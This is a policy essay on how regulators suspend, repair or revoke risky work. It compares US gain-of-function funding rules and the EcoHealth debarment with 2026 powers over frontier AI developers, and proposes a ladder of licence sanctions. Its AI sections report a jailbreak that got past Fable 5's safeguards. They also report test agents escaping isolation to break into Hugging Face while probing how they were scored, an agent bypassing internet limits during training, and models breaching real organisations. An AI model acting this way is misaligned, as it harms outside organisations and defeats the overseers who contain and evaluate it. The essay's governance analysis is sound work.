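Scientists must keep checking their projects for risk after funding begins. If a funded project that the body has not reviewed begins to look potentially dangerous, the scientist should halt it, assess the risks with the university's committee and inform the agency. If the risk of a reviewed project increases, the scientist should halt it while the agency considers whether it needs a new safety plan or another review. If any project may have become dangerous research, the scientist must stop it immediately and notify the university and the agency within 24 hours.

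### What a violation can cost

An agency can suspend, withhold or terminate funding, or revoke it immediately. It can also make a scientist or an institution ineligible for federal life sciences funding for up to five years. One scientist's violation may count as a violation by the university. Failing to recognise and report dangerous research that nobody had planned can bring the same penalties, so a scientist who makes an honest mistake may still be penalised. The policy doesn't guarantee leniency for a scientist who reports within 24 hours.

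Award holders must also confirm that their compliance is material to the government's decision to pay them. This wording supports claims under the False Claims Act, under which someone who knowingly makes a false claim for federal money can owe three times the government's loss, plus penalties. Suppose a university wins a $2 million grant by knowingly making a false statement. If a court treated the whole grant as the loss, the university could owe more than $6 million, compared with a maximum of about $870,000 for one violation of the HHS select agent rules.

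The Justice Department can bring such a case, and so can a private person who knows about the fraud, who then receives a share of any money recovered. A technician may therefore have a stronger reason to speak up than under the select agent programme, whose confidential reporting systems receive very few reports.

### Are there steps between a warning and the loss of funds?

The policy contains no formal warning, no supervised repair plan after a violation, and no guide to which penalty suits which violation. Its "risk mitigation plan" is a condition of funding for potentially dangerous projects, meant to keep them from becoming dangerous ones. A scientist who halts a project before breaking the rules may be able to change the plan and continue, if the agency agrees.

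The general rules on federal grants fill part of the gap. They let an agency add conditions to a grant, such as more frequent reports, or refuse to pay particular costs. NIH already uses a range of penalties in other areas. If NIH discovers after an award that AI substantially wrote the application, it can disallow costs, withhold future awards, suspend some or all of the grant, or terminate it, according to Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a list of regulatory changes. An agency could respond the same way to a university that neglected its annual review of a safety plan, but the policy does not require it to try a mild measure first.

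The White House left the details to agency guidance. The policy gives the deadline for that guidance as 120 days in one passage and 180 in another. NIH is working to the shorter deadline, which fell on 17 November 2026. As of its latest entries, dated 16 November, Harvard Medical School still listed the policy among future changes and had no NIH guidance on it. Nothing had yet been added on remediation, and the projects that NIH suspended in June 2025 had been on hold for about 17 months.

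It is also unclear who decides when to lift a sanction. The funding agency presumably decides whether a halted project can resume, because it approves changes to the safety plan. The policy sets a maximum period of ineligibility for institutions but no test for regaining eligibility early.

A separate proposal would make NIH's role more like that of a licensing authority. In a draft biosafety policy, NIH (2026) proposed requiring institutions that do NIH-supported laboratory research with biohazards to have an NIH-approved written assurance of compliance, valid for four years. If NIH could restrict an assurance to certain kinds of work, it would have a measure between a warning and the loss of a grant. The requirement would still apply only to institutions that take NIH's money.

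### EcoHealth Alliance: from one grant to a five-year ban

EcoHealth Alliance was a New York non-profit that studied viruses in wildlife. From 2014 NIH funded its research on bat coronaviruses, and EcoHealth passed some of the money to the Wuhan Institute of Virology. NIH terminated the grant in April 2020. A few months later it withdrew the termination but suspended the grant, and in 2023 it let the project restart under tighter conditions. By then the HHS inspector general had found that EcoHealth had not monitored the work properly and that NIH had terminated the grant improperly.

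In May 2024 HHS suspended EcoHealth from all federal funding and proposed to debar it, which means excluding it for a fixed period. HHS said EcoHealth had filed a progress report almost two years late and had failed to report promptly that a modified virus had apparently grown in mice beyond the limit set in the grant. EcoHealth had also not provided the Wuhan laboratory's notebooks. EcoHealth disputed the charges and said NIH's computer system had locked it out when it tried to file the report. In January 2025 HHS debarred EcoHealth and its former president, Peter Daszak, for five years.

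An American licence would not have covered the mouse experiments, because they took place in China. Funding gave the government only limited influence there, since NIH could stop paying but could not send inspectors to read the notebooks. The ban came more than three years after the late report arrived, and did not produce the missing records. It also cut EcoHealth off from federal money for work unrelated to Wuhan. That is defensible if HHS no longer trusted anything the organisation reported, which was much the same reason BIS gave for reviving its ban on ZTE.

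Under the general federal rules, an organisation has 30 days to contest a suspension or proposed debarment, and an agency official decides. Debarment should generally last no more than three years, though the official can impose a longer period. The organisation can later ask for the period to be shortened, for example because it has replaced its management. If agencies follow these rules when they impose the new policy's five-year bans, excluded institutions will have a way to regain eligibility early that the policy itself does not describe.

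### How a funding condition compares with a licence

Unlike the select agent programme, the policy covers pathogens that are on no list and applies to federally funded research abroad. However, it has less control over research that the government does not fund. Universities that receive federal life sciences money must look for risky research funded by others and report it every year, but the policy only encourages them to stop it. A university could apparently use a foundation's money for an experiment that the government refuses to fund, and comply by reporting it. A company that takes no federal money need not report, although not reporting may affect its eligibility for federal funding later. The White House acknowledges that stopping all dangerous gain-of-function research in the United States would require further legislation.

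A funder can in principle stop one project and leave the rest of the laboratory alone, but stopping payment is a crude way to control a pathogen. Under a select agent suspension, the laboratory must secure its stocks. The policy has no equivalent rule for a project that loses its funding, and the grant may have been paying the people who looked after the freezers. The five-year ban is cruder still, because it could halt a university's cancer research over the conduct of one virologist. Like the very large penalties that Coffee described, it may be too severe for agencies to use against a major university.

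Funders can stop work quickly. NIH's notice of June 2025 applied to a whole field on the day it came out, and the duty to halt dangerous work can take effect before any official knows about the problem. Inspectors, by contrast, have to deal with one laboratory at a time, and in 2021 the select agent programme took four weeks after an inspection to suspend one. Restoring work has been much slower than stopping it, at least for the projects suspended in 2025.

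Grant holders have weaker protection than licensees. The policy provides no appeal of its own. Under the terms of new awards, NIH can also terminate a grant that no longer serves its priorities, as far as the law permits. HHS can suspend a select agent registration without a breach too, but for safety or security reasons rather than a change in priorities. Grant holders can still go to court. Federal judges ordered NIH to reverse some of the more than 2,500 grant terminations it made between March and June 2025, which went far beyond pathogen research, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *HHS to stop funding ‘dangerous’ life sciences research*.

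### The dispute over where to draw the line

ASM, formerly the American Society for Microbiology, says the policy defines the research it restricts too broadly. It argues that stopping this research would make the country less able to deal with infectious diseases and future outbreaks. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* reported that ASM's chief strategy officer, Allen Segal, welcomed the attempt to hold other countries to American standards. But he said the United States should invest in safe facilities and training rather than risk prohibiting research that helps to detect, prevent and treat illness.

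HHS argues that the government should not fund research that could put Americans at risk, and that the policy preserves work on vaccines, treatments and diagnostics. In *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, NIH director Jay Bhattacharya (2026) added that work with biological agents can carry inherent risk even with strong safeguards. This is the closest the government has come to answering Segal. Training makes an accident less likely but cannot rule it out, and if an accident could start a pandemic, even a small chance of one may be too high.

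The harder cases are experiments that are both useful and risky. To learn how quickly a new antibiotic will stop working, scientists may grow bacteria until some become resistant, and conferring resistance is on the policy's list. The ban applies only if the experiment could also have significant negative consequences for society. A footnote adds that reviewers should weigh those consequences against the benefits for medicine, but the policy does not explain how. In *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, the virologist Simon Wain-Hobson welcomes case-by-case review of uncertain research because no list could anticipate every experiment. He is probably right about lists, but a scientist who could lose five years of funding for misjudging an experiment has a strong reason to avoid any that the ban might cover, including some of the work that HHS says it wants to preserve.

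## Who can make a frontier AI developer stop or repair, and what did the pauses of 2026 show?

As of early December 2026, no country or US state appears to require a licence to develop frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models). Several bills in Congress would let officials suspend or shut down dangerous systems, but none had become law as of November, according to Tam's *United States*.

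China probably comes closest. The Cyberspace Administration of China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) require a security assessment for services offered to the public that could influence opinion. Officials can suspend a service if its provider refuses to correct a violation. But the rules do not apply to a model that its developer does not offer to the public, so a company can train one without this assessment.

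New York will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to register by 1 January 2027, and the state may act against those that do not, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*. This registration seems to be only a filing, whereas registration in the select agent programme amounts to a licence. Nothing in that account suggests that a company must pass a test first, or that the state can refuse to register it.

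Even without a licensing system, governments can stop a model. In June 2026 the US government took two of the world's most capable models off the market for 18 days, under the same body of export law it had used against ZTE.

### Eighteen days without Claude Fable 5

The American company Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both run on the same underlying model. Fable had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks and was available to the public, while Mythos had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive work.

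According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company received an order at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June to deny all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, access to both models. It could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

The order was a letter from Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary. It required Anthropic to apply for an export licence "until further notice" and threatened criminal and civil penalties, but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to a Bloomberg report carried by News Times (2026). Published accounts mention no conditions for lifting the restrictions. By contrast, the laboratory that the select agent programme suspended in March 2021 knew which five things it had to do.

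Researchers at Amazon had found a "jailbreak", a way of prompting Fable to get past its safeguards. Fable then identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. Accounts differ on how serious this was. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reported that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that opened up the full cyber abilities of the more advanced model. Anthropic said in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that every model it tested, including much weaker ones, could produce the same demonstration. Anonymous sources cited by The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* suggested that officials feared a group linked to China might reach Mythos through the flaw.

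If Anthropic is right, the order did little to reduce the danger, because an attacker could have used another model. But Anthropic had an obvious interest in that conclusion, and officials may have known more than they disclosed.

Anthropic repaired the fault while the models were off. It trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that detects and blocks dangerous requests, and said this stopped Amazon's technique in more than 99 per cent of cases. The classifier also blocks harmless coding requests more often. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing body, examined the old and new safeguards.

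Commerce then lifted the controls in stages. On 26 June it allowed named organisations to use Mythos again, after deciding that appropriate safeguards were in place (Axios, *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, 2026). On 30 June it ended the licence requirement for both models, and Fable returned worldwide the next day. In exchange, Anthropic promised to tell the government about any malicious activity it found, to search for security risks and deal with them, and to help write standards for later models.

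The Army's laboratory at Fort Detrick needed eight months to regain its full registration. Part of the difference is probably that a company can retrain a classifier much faster than a laboratory can replace its waste treatment. Politics may also have played a part. The Next Web noted that several outlets attributed the reversal to criticism from industry and fear that foreign rivals would gain ground. As with ZTE, outsiders cannot tell how much the repairs contributed to the reversal.

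### Was the order lawful?

The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, which its export-control bureau, BIS, can send to tell one company confidentially that it needs a licence for a particular export. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) called it novel both to treat an AI model as an item under these rules and to treat access to the model as an export.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains the difficulty. Under the export rules, releasing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States counts as an export to that person's home country. But a Fable user receives only answers, not the source code or the weights, which are the numbers a model learns in training. BIS has said that potential access to a technology is not a release, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside the rules.

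The government could reply that a model's answers are enough, because a rival can train its own model on the responses to huge numbers of questions. This method is called distillation, and Anthropic itself has complained that foreign laboratories use it. The essay responds that engineers can also reconstruct source code, with difficulty, from the version of a program that a computer runs. The rules still exclude that version from this kind of export.

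The department also relied on a rule about military intelligence in specified countries, but its order covered foreign nationals from every country. The company Legion Legaltech sued on 23 June, a week before the controls ended. In a letter, House members asked whether the department had followed the export statute's interagency and public notice process (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, told a House committee in July that there had been no interagency review and that the law did not require one, according to S&P Global (2026).

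Even if the order was lawful, export control is a poor substitute for a licence. It governs who receives a technology, but some of the most serious incidents of 2026 happened during developers' own tests and training, and keeping foreigners away from a model would not have prevented them. The power to issue such orders may also work as a threat. DW reported that OpenAI had received a request to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners. OpenAI would have found this hard to refuse because a competitor had just lost its main product.

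### Powers in Europe and the American states

The European Union has the clearest power to withdraw a model. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the EU's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) against providers of general-purpose models. Under Article 93 it can request that a provider:

- comply with its duties under the act
- reduce a systemic risk, if an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern
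- restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it.

The act requires an evaluation only for the second of these. The Commission can request a recall whenever it considers one "necessary and appropriate", so it has about as much discretion as HHS has over a laboratory's registration.

The Commission can first hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider. If the provider of a high-risk model offers to reduce the danger, the Commission can make that offer legally binding and close the matter. This works much like the US nuclear regulator's confirmatory orders.

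The Commission makes requests under Article 93, but a company that ignores one risks a fine under Article 101 of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum would be €600 million. The Commission can also fine a provider that gives misleading information or refuses access for an evaluation. Neither article lets officials switch a model off themselves, so a company could in theory pay the fine and keep selling the model, at least until the Commission acted again.

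The act does not cover research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. The Commission could therefore order the recall of a model that people are using, but probably could not halt the training of its successor.

American state laws on frontier AI rely mainly on disclosure. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes the laws of California, New York and Illinois as centred on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports. A safety framework is a company's published account of how it will assess and control severe risks.

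California's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), in force since January 2026, legally requires large developers to follow their own frameworks. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. A large developer whose framework commits it to pause under certain conditions can therefore face a penalty for continuing when those conditions are met, but it writes the framework itself and can keep it vague.

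New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Even the larger sum is 0.6 per cent of annual revenue for the smallest company the law covers. The law requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. Illinois has added independent audits from 2028, which could show whether a company has made the repairs it promised.

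Congress may override some of these state laws, which would take away powers the states have barely begun to use. In September, Senate negotiators were discussing a draft that would do this while giving the federal government the power to block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*).

### Powers to investigate, and promises

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, is investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers. An official confirmed this on 30 September, according to Reuters' *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026). There is no licence for the FTC to withdraw, but it can sue over deceptive conduct and negotiate a settlement. Such a settlement can require a company to delete a model, as in 2021, when the photo app Everalbum had to delete face-recognition models it had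 built from users' pictures.

States can also ask a court to restrict a developer. In a child safety lawsuit, Florida is seeking restrictions on OpenAI's future model development that TLT (2026), a British law firm, calls unprecedented. If Florida wins, a judge might restrict training before any specialist regulator can.

The White House accord of September 2026 is only a promise, and nobody can use it to make a company correct a fault that an auditor finds. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and the chipmaker Nvidia signed it with President Trump, who has encouraged the industry to police itself. It asks companies to have internal and external auditors assess safety, according to the Associated Press's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026).

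| Power | Stop | Repair | Investigate | Publicly known use by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Restriction, withdrawal or recall | Measures to reduce risk; binding commitments | Information requests and model evaluations | None |
| US export controls | Licence requirement for foreign access | Only by bargaining | BIS can investigate violations | Anthropic, June 2026 |
| California law | No express power | Penalty for breaking the company's own framework | Incident reports; the attorney general can sue | No penalty |
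| New York law | No express power | Published frameworks, with penalties | Incident reports; a new state office | Not yet in force |
| Illinois law | No express power | Published frameworks | Incident reports; independent audits from 2028 | Not yet in force |
| FTC | Through a court or a settlement | Settlement terms | Yes | Investigation under way |
| White House accord | No | Voluntary | Internal and external auditors | Signed on 29 September |

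Other governments are still deciding what powers they want. In Britain, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists a "power to stop" among the gaps in the law, along with controls on training and on companies' internal use of their models. The British government has proposed a power to inspect and test AI companies anywhere in the world, according to *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026). On 10 November, Australia announced plans for a regulator with "significant penalties" but had not yet published a draft law, according to Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026).

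### What licensing proposals would let officials do

Early proposals gave more detail on how a developer would obtain a licence than on how it could lose one. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) recommended safety standards, registration and reporting, and ways of making companies comply, which could include a supervisor with enforcement powers or a licensing system. It also warned that regulation could entrench the largest companies or come under their influence. It did not specify which breach should lead to which sanction.

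Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley's *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act* (2023) called for an independent body to license sophisticated general-purpose models, audit applicants and work with state attorneys general. The framework would also have let injured people sue. It did not explain when the body should suspend a licence or accept a repair plan.

Their later bill, S. 2938, introduced in 2025, has a stronger sanction but covers less. It would forbid companies to deploy an advanced system unless they took part in a federal testing programme, and companies that broke this rule would face a penalty of at least $1 million a day (text on congress.wiki). The ban would apply at deployment, which could be months after the training that created the danger. Officials would also have to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight within 360 days, so a full licensing system might come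 later. In September 2026 Hawley and Blumenthal were pressing for a vote on their AI bill, according to *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026).

The AI Kill Switch Act, from Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, would let the Department of Homeland Security order an AI system slowed or shut down after an incident, without requiring its developer to hold a licence. Companies would have to keep the ability to shut their systems down. The bill covers systems that cost more than $100 million to train. If the operator offers a system to others, the system must also have earned the operator at least $500 million in the previous year. Penalties would reach $2 million a day, or $20 million for defying an emergency order, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

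A system earning $500 million a year brings in about $1.4 million a day, so even the lower penalty would exceed its revenue. A system earning $20 billion a year brings in about $55 million a day, and its owner might gain by defying an emergency order for a week. Setting the penalty as a percentage of revenue, as the EU does, would avoid this problem.

The most restrictive bill is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar. Its definition of superintelligence includes systems that match or exceed human abilities across a broad range of tasks. It would ban these systems and pause all advanced AI development until a new federal regulator had rules and a review process, according to Sanders and Casar in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. Companies would then need a permit. Wilkins (2026) reported in *Democrats Considering Crackdown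 That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models* that the regulator would have complete access to companies' data centres and software, and that violators could face up to 20 years in prison or a ten-year ban from the industry.

An industry ban would punish the people who made the decision, which Coffee thought fines on companies often fail to do. The pause is harder to defend as a safety measure for any particular company, because no company could shorten it by making repairs. The scientists whose NIH projects stopped in June 2025 were in the same position.

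Representative Pramila Jayapal has outlined a charter system modelled on bank supervision. Companies worth $1 billion or more would need approval from Congress, and every charter would need renewal after ten years. Executives would certify safety and compliance each quarter under penalty of perjury. This would make it easier to refer a dishonest executive to prosecutors, since the government would not have to prove that a false report was also a fraud. The framework does not yet define an "AI company", and Jayapal had not introduced it as a bill by late November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026).

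Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027, but Trump opposes measures that might hinder the industry. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes the scope and timing of any law as uncertain. For now, developers decide for themselves when to stop training.

### The Hugging Face break-in

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents (systems that plan and act with little supervision) broke into Hugging Face, a company that runs a platform for sharing AI models. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. Four days later, OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried it out during an internal test of their ability to attack computer systems. The test used an unreleased OpenAI model.

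On 26 August, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, published a *Brief independent investigation* (2026) of the agents' behaviour. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had joined the attack. METR thought they were mainly trying to find out how the test scored them.

The victim announced the break-in before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible, so the warning came from outside, as it had at Dugway. A regulator that relied only on developers' reports would have heard nothing from OpenAI for at least a week after the attack.

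The laws and bills aimed at frontier AI might not have covered the incident. Lieu and Moran introduced their shutdown bill two days after OpenAI's disclosure, but it excludes incidents inside "structured testing" and applies to systems that companies offer to others. California's definition of a critical safety incident covers a loss of control that causes death or injury, and a model deceiving its developer in a way that raises catastrophic risk. Lawyers could dispute whether a break-in that injured nobody qualifies. The select agent programme avoids this argument by requiring laboratories to report every release, even if nobody falls ill.

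### OpenAI stops, restarts and stops again

OpenAI first tightened its internal controls. On 7 August it said it could not rule out a critical level of cyber capability in its next model, GPT-6 Astra, and paused the internal work on Astra that did not meet the new standard. On 18 August it announced that it had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). The pause covered reinforcement learning meant to prepare models for release. In this kind of training, a model practises tasks and developers reward success.

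OpenAI delayed a larger training run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). It still began to release Astra, its most capable model, on 3 September, less than two months after the break-in. It restricted the model's most dangerous cyber abilities to a small group.

Two outside organisations, METR and Redwood Research, published reports on the break-in two days before the larger run restarted. The reports gave the public an account that did not come only from OpenAI. But the two organisations were investigating an incident and had no legal power to prevent the restart, so the decision remained with OpenAI.

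On 20 September an agent in an OpenAI training run got around limits on its internet access and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped the run. By 25 September it had also said it would pause all other training and testing of its most capable models, and any use of them with outside tools, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). The Associated Press instead linked the pause to incidents over the summer in which agents probed US government websites. Both may have contributed.

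The new failure came 23 days after the August restart. The first repairs did not cover the fault that appeared next, as had happened at Merial's vaccine plant in 2007. OpenAI stopped the affected run itself, which suggests its monitoring worked better in September than in July.

OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was confident it had additional safeguards. It is unclear whether or when that pause ended. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) describes how OpenAI also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests. Giving up a planned product is costly, so it is better evidence of restraint than a pause of unknown length.

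### Anthropic's pause

On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into three real organisations during security tests that it had set up incorrectly. The incidents dated back to April. Malicious software from Mythos 5, one of the three models, ran on 15 computer systems, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026).

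Anthropic stopped its external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August. Other work continued, and Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 on 1 September. The pause resembles a partial suspension, which is sensible if the danger is confined to the activities that stop. Anthropic made that judgement itself, a few weeks after learning that its tests had not been confined as it had believed.

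In September Anthropic disclosed a fourth hacking incident. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, also promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company, and OpenAI said it would do the same. The evaluators could check a repair before training resumed, but neither company is known to have given them a veto.

The table compares the three voluntary pauses with the government's order in June.

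| | Trigger | What stopped | What continued | Duration | Restart test | Who checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commerce Department order, June | Jailbreak of Fable 5 | All access to two models | Anthropic's other models | 18 days | Safeguards and commitments that satisfied Commerce | Commerce, with tests by CAISI |
| OpenAI, August | Hugging Face break-in | Some reinforcement learning, including its largest planned run | Work that met the tighter controls | Two weeks; largest run on hold until 28 August | Stronger controls; exact test unclear | OpenAI |
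| OpenAI, September | An agent's outside contact during training, and perhaps earlier incidents | Training, testing and tool use of its most capable models | Apparently work on less capable models | Announced by 25 September; end unclear | OpenAI's confidence in new safeguards | OpenAI |
| Anthropic, summer | Break-ins during its own tests | External cyber evaluations and riskier training environments | Product releases | Several weeks for the training environments | Unclear | Anthropic |

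### What a voluntary pause lacks

A company can end a voluntary pause whenever it likes. It may have good technical reasons for restarting, but it also has to pay for computers while they stand idle. Anthropic has reportedly committed at least $518 billion to computing over the coming decade and cannot cancel about 80 per cent of it, according to the Common Dreams opinion article *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts*. The part it cannot cancel averages roughly $3.5 billion a month. Much of that capacity would still serve customers during a pause in training, but the pressure to restart would grow each week.

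Competition adds to that pressure, since one company's pause does not bind its rivals. The June order had the same weakness, because Commerce restricted one developer and customers could move to another. An authority that licensed every developer could at least apply the same restart test to all of them.

Companies can also withdraw a promise to pause. A press release from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders quotes earlier commitments by Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic to stop or delay work if their safeguards fell behind. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its version of that pledge, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). It still paused some of its work that summer, so a company may stop even without a pledge. But regulators and competitors can't plan around a decision that depends on what the company's leaders think at the time.

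A voluntary pause gives outsiders no right to the facts. OpenAI's agents also got into an Australian government health website, and the Australian government called the company's disclosure inadequate. A licensing authority could have demanded the records and refused to allow a restart until it had read them. The companies published a good deal about their failures in 2026, probably more than the select agent programme publishes about a suspended laboratory, but they chose what to include.

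A government order does not automatically solve these problems. In June, the Commerce Department gave Anthropic no detailed reasons for its order and did not consult other agencies through a formal review. The order also did not cover training, whereas the companies halted training themselves within weeks of finding a problem. Developers will often know about a danger first, so a rule that made them wait for an official before stopping would be worse than having no rule.

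The difference matters most when a developer resumes training. If OpenAI did so before its new safeguards were ready, no American authority would have a power designed to make it stop again. California could seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, but only if OpenAI had broken its published framework or another duty under the state's law.

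## How could a licence for frontier AI development combine suspension, remediation and referral?

A licence would supply the missing power, because a developer without a valid one could not lawfully train a frontier model. Officials would still have to decide how much to stop. In a laboratory they can close one room, exclude one scientist or ban work with one pathogen. A developer's work also divides into parts that an authority could halt separately:

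- a training run, which may last for months
- a class of training environment (the simulated settings in which a model practises tasks), such as every environment that involves hacking
- the company's internal use of a model, for instance to write its own software
- public access to a model
- one capability, such as finding flaws in other people's software
- all of the company's work on frontier models.

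A suspended laboratory keeps its pathogens in locked freezers. A suspended developer would similarly store a model's weights securely and not run them. Weights are easier to store than infected animals because they need no care. But a thief can copy them and leave the original in place, so an order to store weights should require a list of every copy, including those held by cloud companies and business partners.

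### Pieces that already exist

*Deployment Corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) lists what a developer can do when a model proves dangerous after release. The mildest measures block particular users or limit how many requests they can make. Stronger ones filter the model's answers, remove a capability, cut the model off from outside tools or ban high-stakes uses. In the worst cases, the developer can withdraw the model, switch off the computers that run it or destroy the model.

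O'Brien and colleagues also distinguish containment, which limits the spread of harm, from remediation, which fixes the cause. If someone uses a model to design a pathogen, closing that person's account is containment, and retraining the model to refuse such requests is remediation. The select agent programme separates suspension from corrective action in much the same way. O'Brien and colleagues intend their framework mainly for companies to apply to themselves, but they suggest that governments could make such plans compulsory.

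*Certified Safe* (2024) proposes that developers should need an authorisation for each training run. A new agency would check that the run's scale, data and operations matched the authorisation. If a model a third of the way through training already equalled the best in the world and seemed likely to improve much further, a board could force the developer to pause. The trigger is a badly wrong prediction, so the board could act without an accident or a breach. This is a little like the fuel temperature limit that closed the NIST reactor, except that the board could choose not to act.

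An authority also needs to know that training has stopped. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes chips that need a temporary cryptographic key. Each key unlocks a set amount of computation, after which the chip shuts down or slows until its operator obtains another. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) suggests that only developers that have passed an audit should get such keys for very large training runs. The authority could then revoke permission by not renewing it.

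Chips that needed a key from officials to train a model would reverse the usual default, because work would stop unless officials acted. That is attractive when a developer is defying an order. But in autumn 2025, a lapse in government funding delayed the select agent programme's inspection reports for weeks. If the same officials had issued training keys, a budget dispute could have halted every developer in the country, however safe. Without such chips, an authority would have to rely on inspections and on records from the cloud companies that rent out computers.

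A draft bill that Anthropic has shown to members of Congress would give the government a much narrower power. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety bill to lawmakers, Politico reports*, the government could block a model only if there was a foreseeable and imminent risk that it would cause over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or damage above $1 billion. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge in Washington to order the block, and no other agency could suspend a model. Outside evaluators would register with the department and report any such risk within 72 hours of completing their assessment.

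### A ladder of measures

The table below combines these proposals with the practice of existing regulators. The last column shows where each step comes from. The steps marked "New" and all the deadlines are inventions for this comparison.

| Step | Trigger | Deadline | Restoration test | Who verifies | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary correction | A fault unlikely to cause harm soon, such as gaps in the incident log | 10 days | Work continues; the developer sends proof | The authority, through spot checks | Select agent programme |
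| Corrective action plan | Serious or repeated faults without a present danger | Urgent repairs in 7 days, the rest by dates in a binding order | Work continues; each repair passes a test that the developer did not design | A registered outside evaluator | US nuclear orders; evaluators from the draft bill that CNA described |
| Limit on one capability or group of users | A safeguard fails, but the danger involves only that ability or group | 24 hours | The repaired safeguard resists the original attack and new variants | Government testers | O'Brien and colleagues; the test is new |
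| Halt to a training run or class of environment | A run far exceeds its predicted ability, or an agent escapes its test environment | Immediately, with a report in 24 hours | The developer can explain the cause, and the rebuilt environment holds a test agent | An outside evaluator; the authority approves the restart | *Certified Safe* for training runs; the rest is new |
| Halt to internal use | A model exceeds its permissions on the company's own systems | 24 hours | A month of limited use without a repeat, with logs that the model cannot alter | Inspectors based at the company | New |
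| Withdrawal from the public | A severe danger that narrower limits cannot contain | 24 hours, with a substitute for customers whose safety depends on the service | Independent reviewers approve the model's return | The reviewers and the authority | O'Brien and colleagues |
| Full suspension | A danger whose extent nobody knows, a broken plan or a refusal to admit inspectors | Training stops immediately, other work within 72 hours; the company locks its weights | Each activity meets its own test and resumes separately | The authority | Select agent programme |
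| Revocation | The company will not or cannot comply, or cannot keep its weights secure | After a hearing, unless theft is imminent | None; the company must apply again | The authority, which confirms that the company has no copies left | Select agent programme |
| Referral, alongside any other step | A knowingly false statement, a concealed incident or a full suspension | 5 working days | None; a restart does not depend on the outcome | A separate investigator | Select agent programme |

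An authority could skip the milder measures. For example, it could halt a company's work immediately after a dangerous escape, even if the company had been honest and had a perfect record.

The halt to internal use has no close equivalent in a laboratory. A model that no customer has used can still write the company's code and help to train its successor. In *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, Lorica (2026) is sceptical of new AI regulation but considers testing models before such internal use more practical than banning self-improving AI, which is hard to define. He also asks who would set the criteria and decide whether a model is safe enough. Under the ladder, the authority would write the test into the licence and an outside evaluator would run it.

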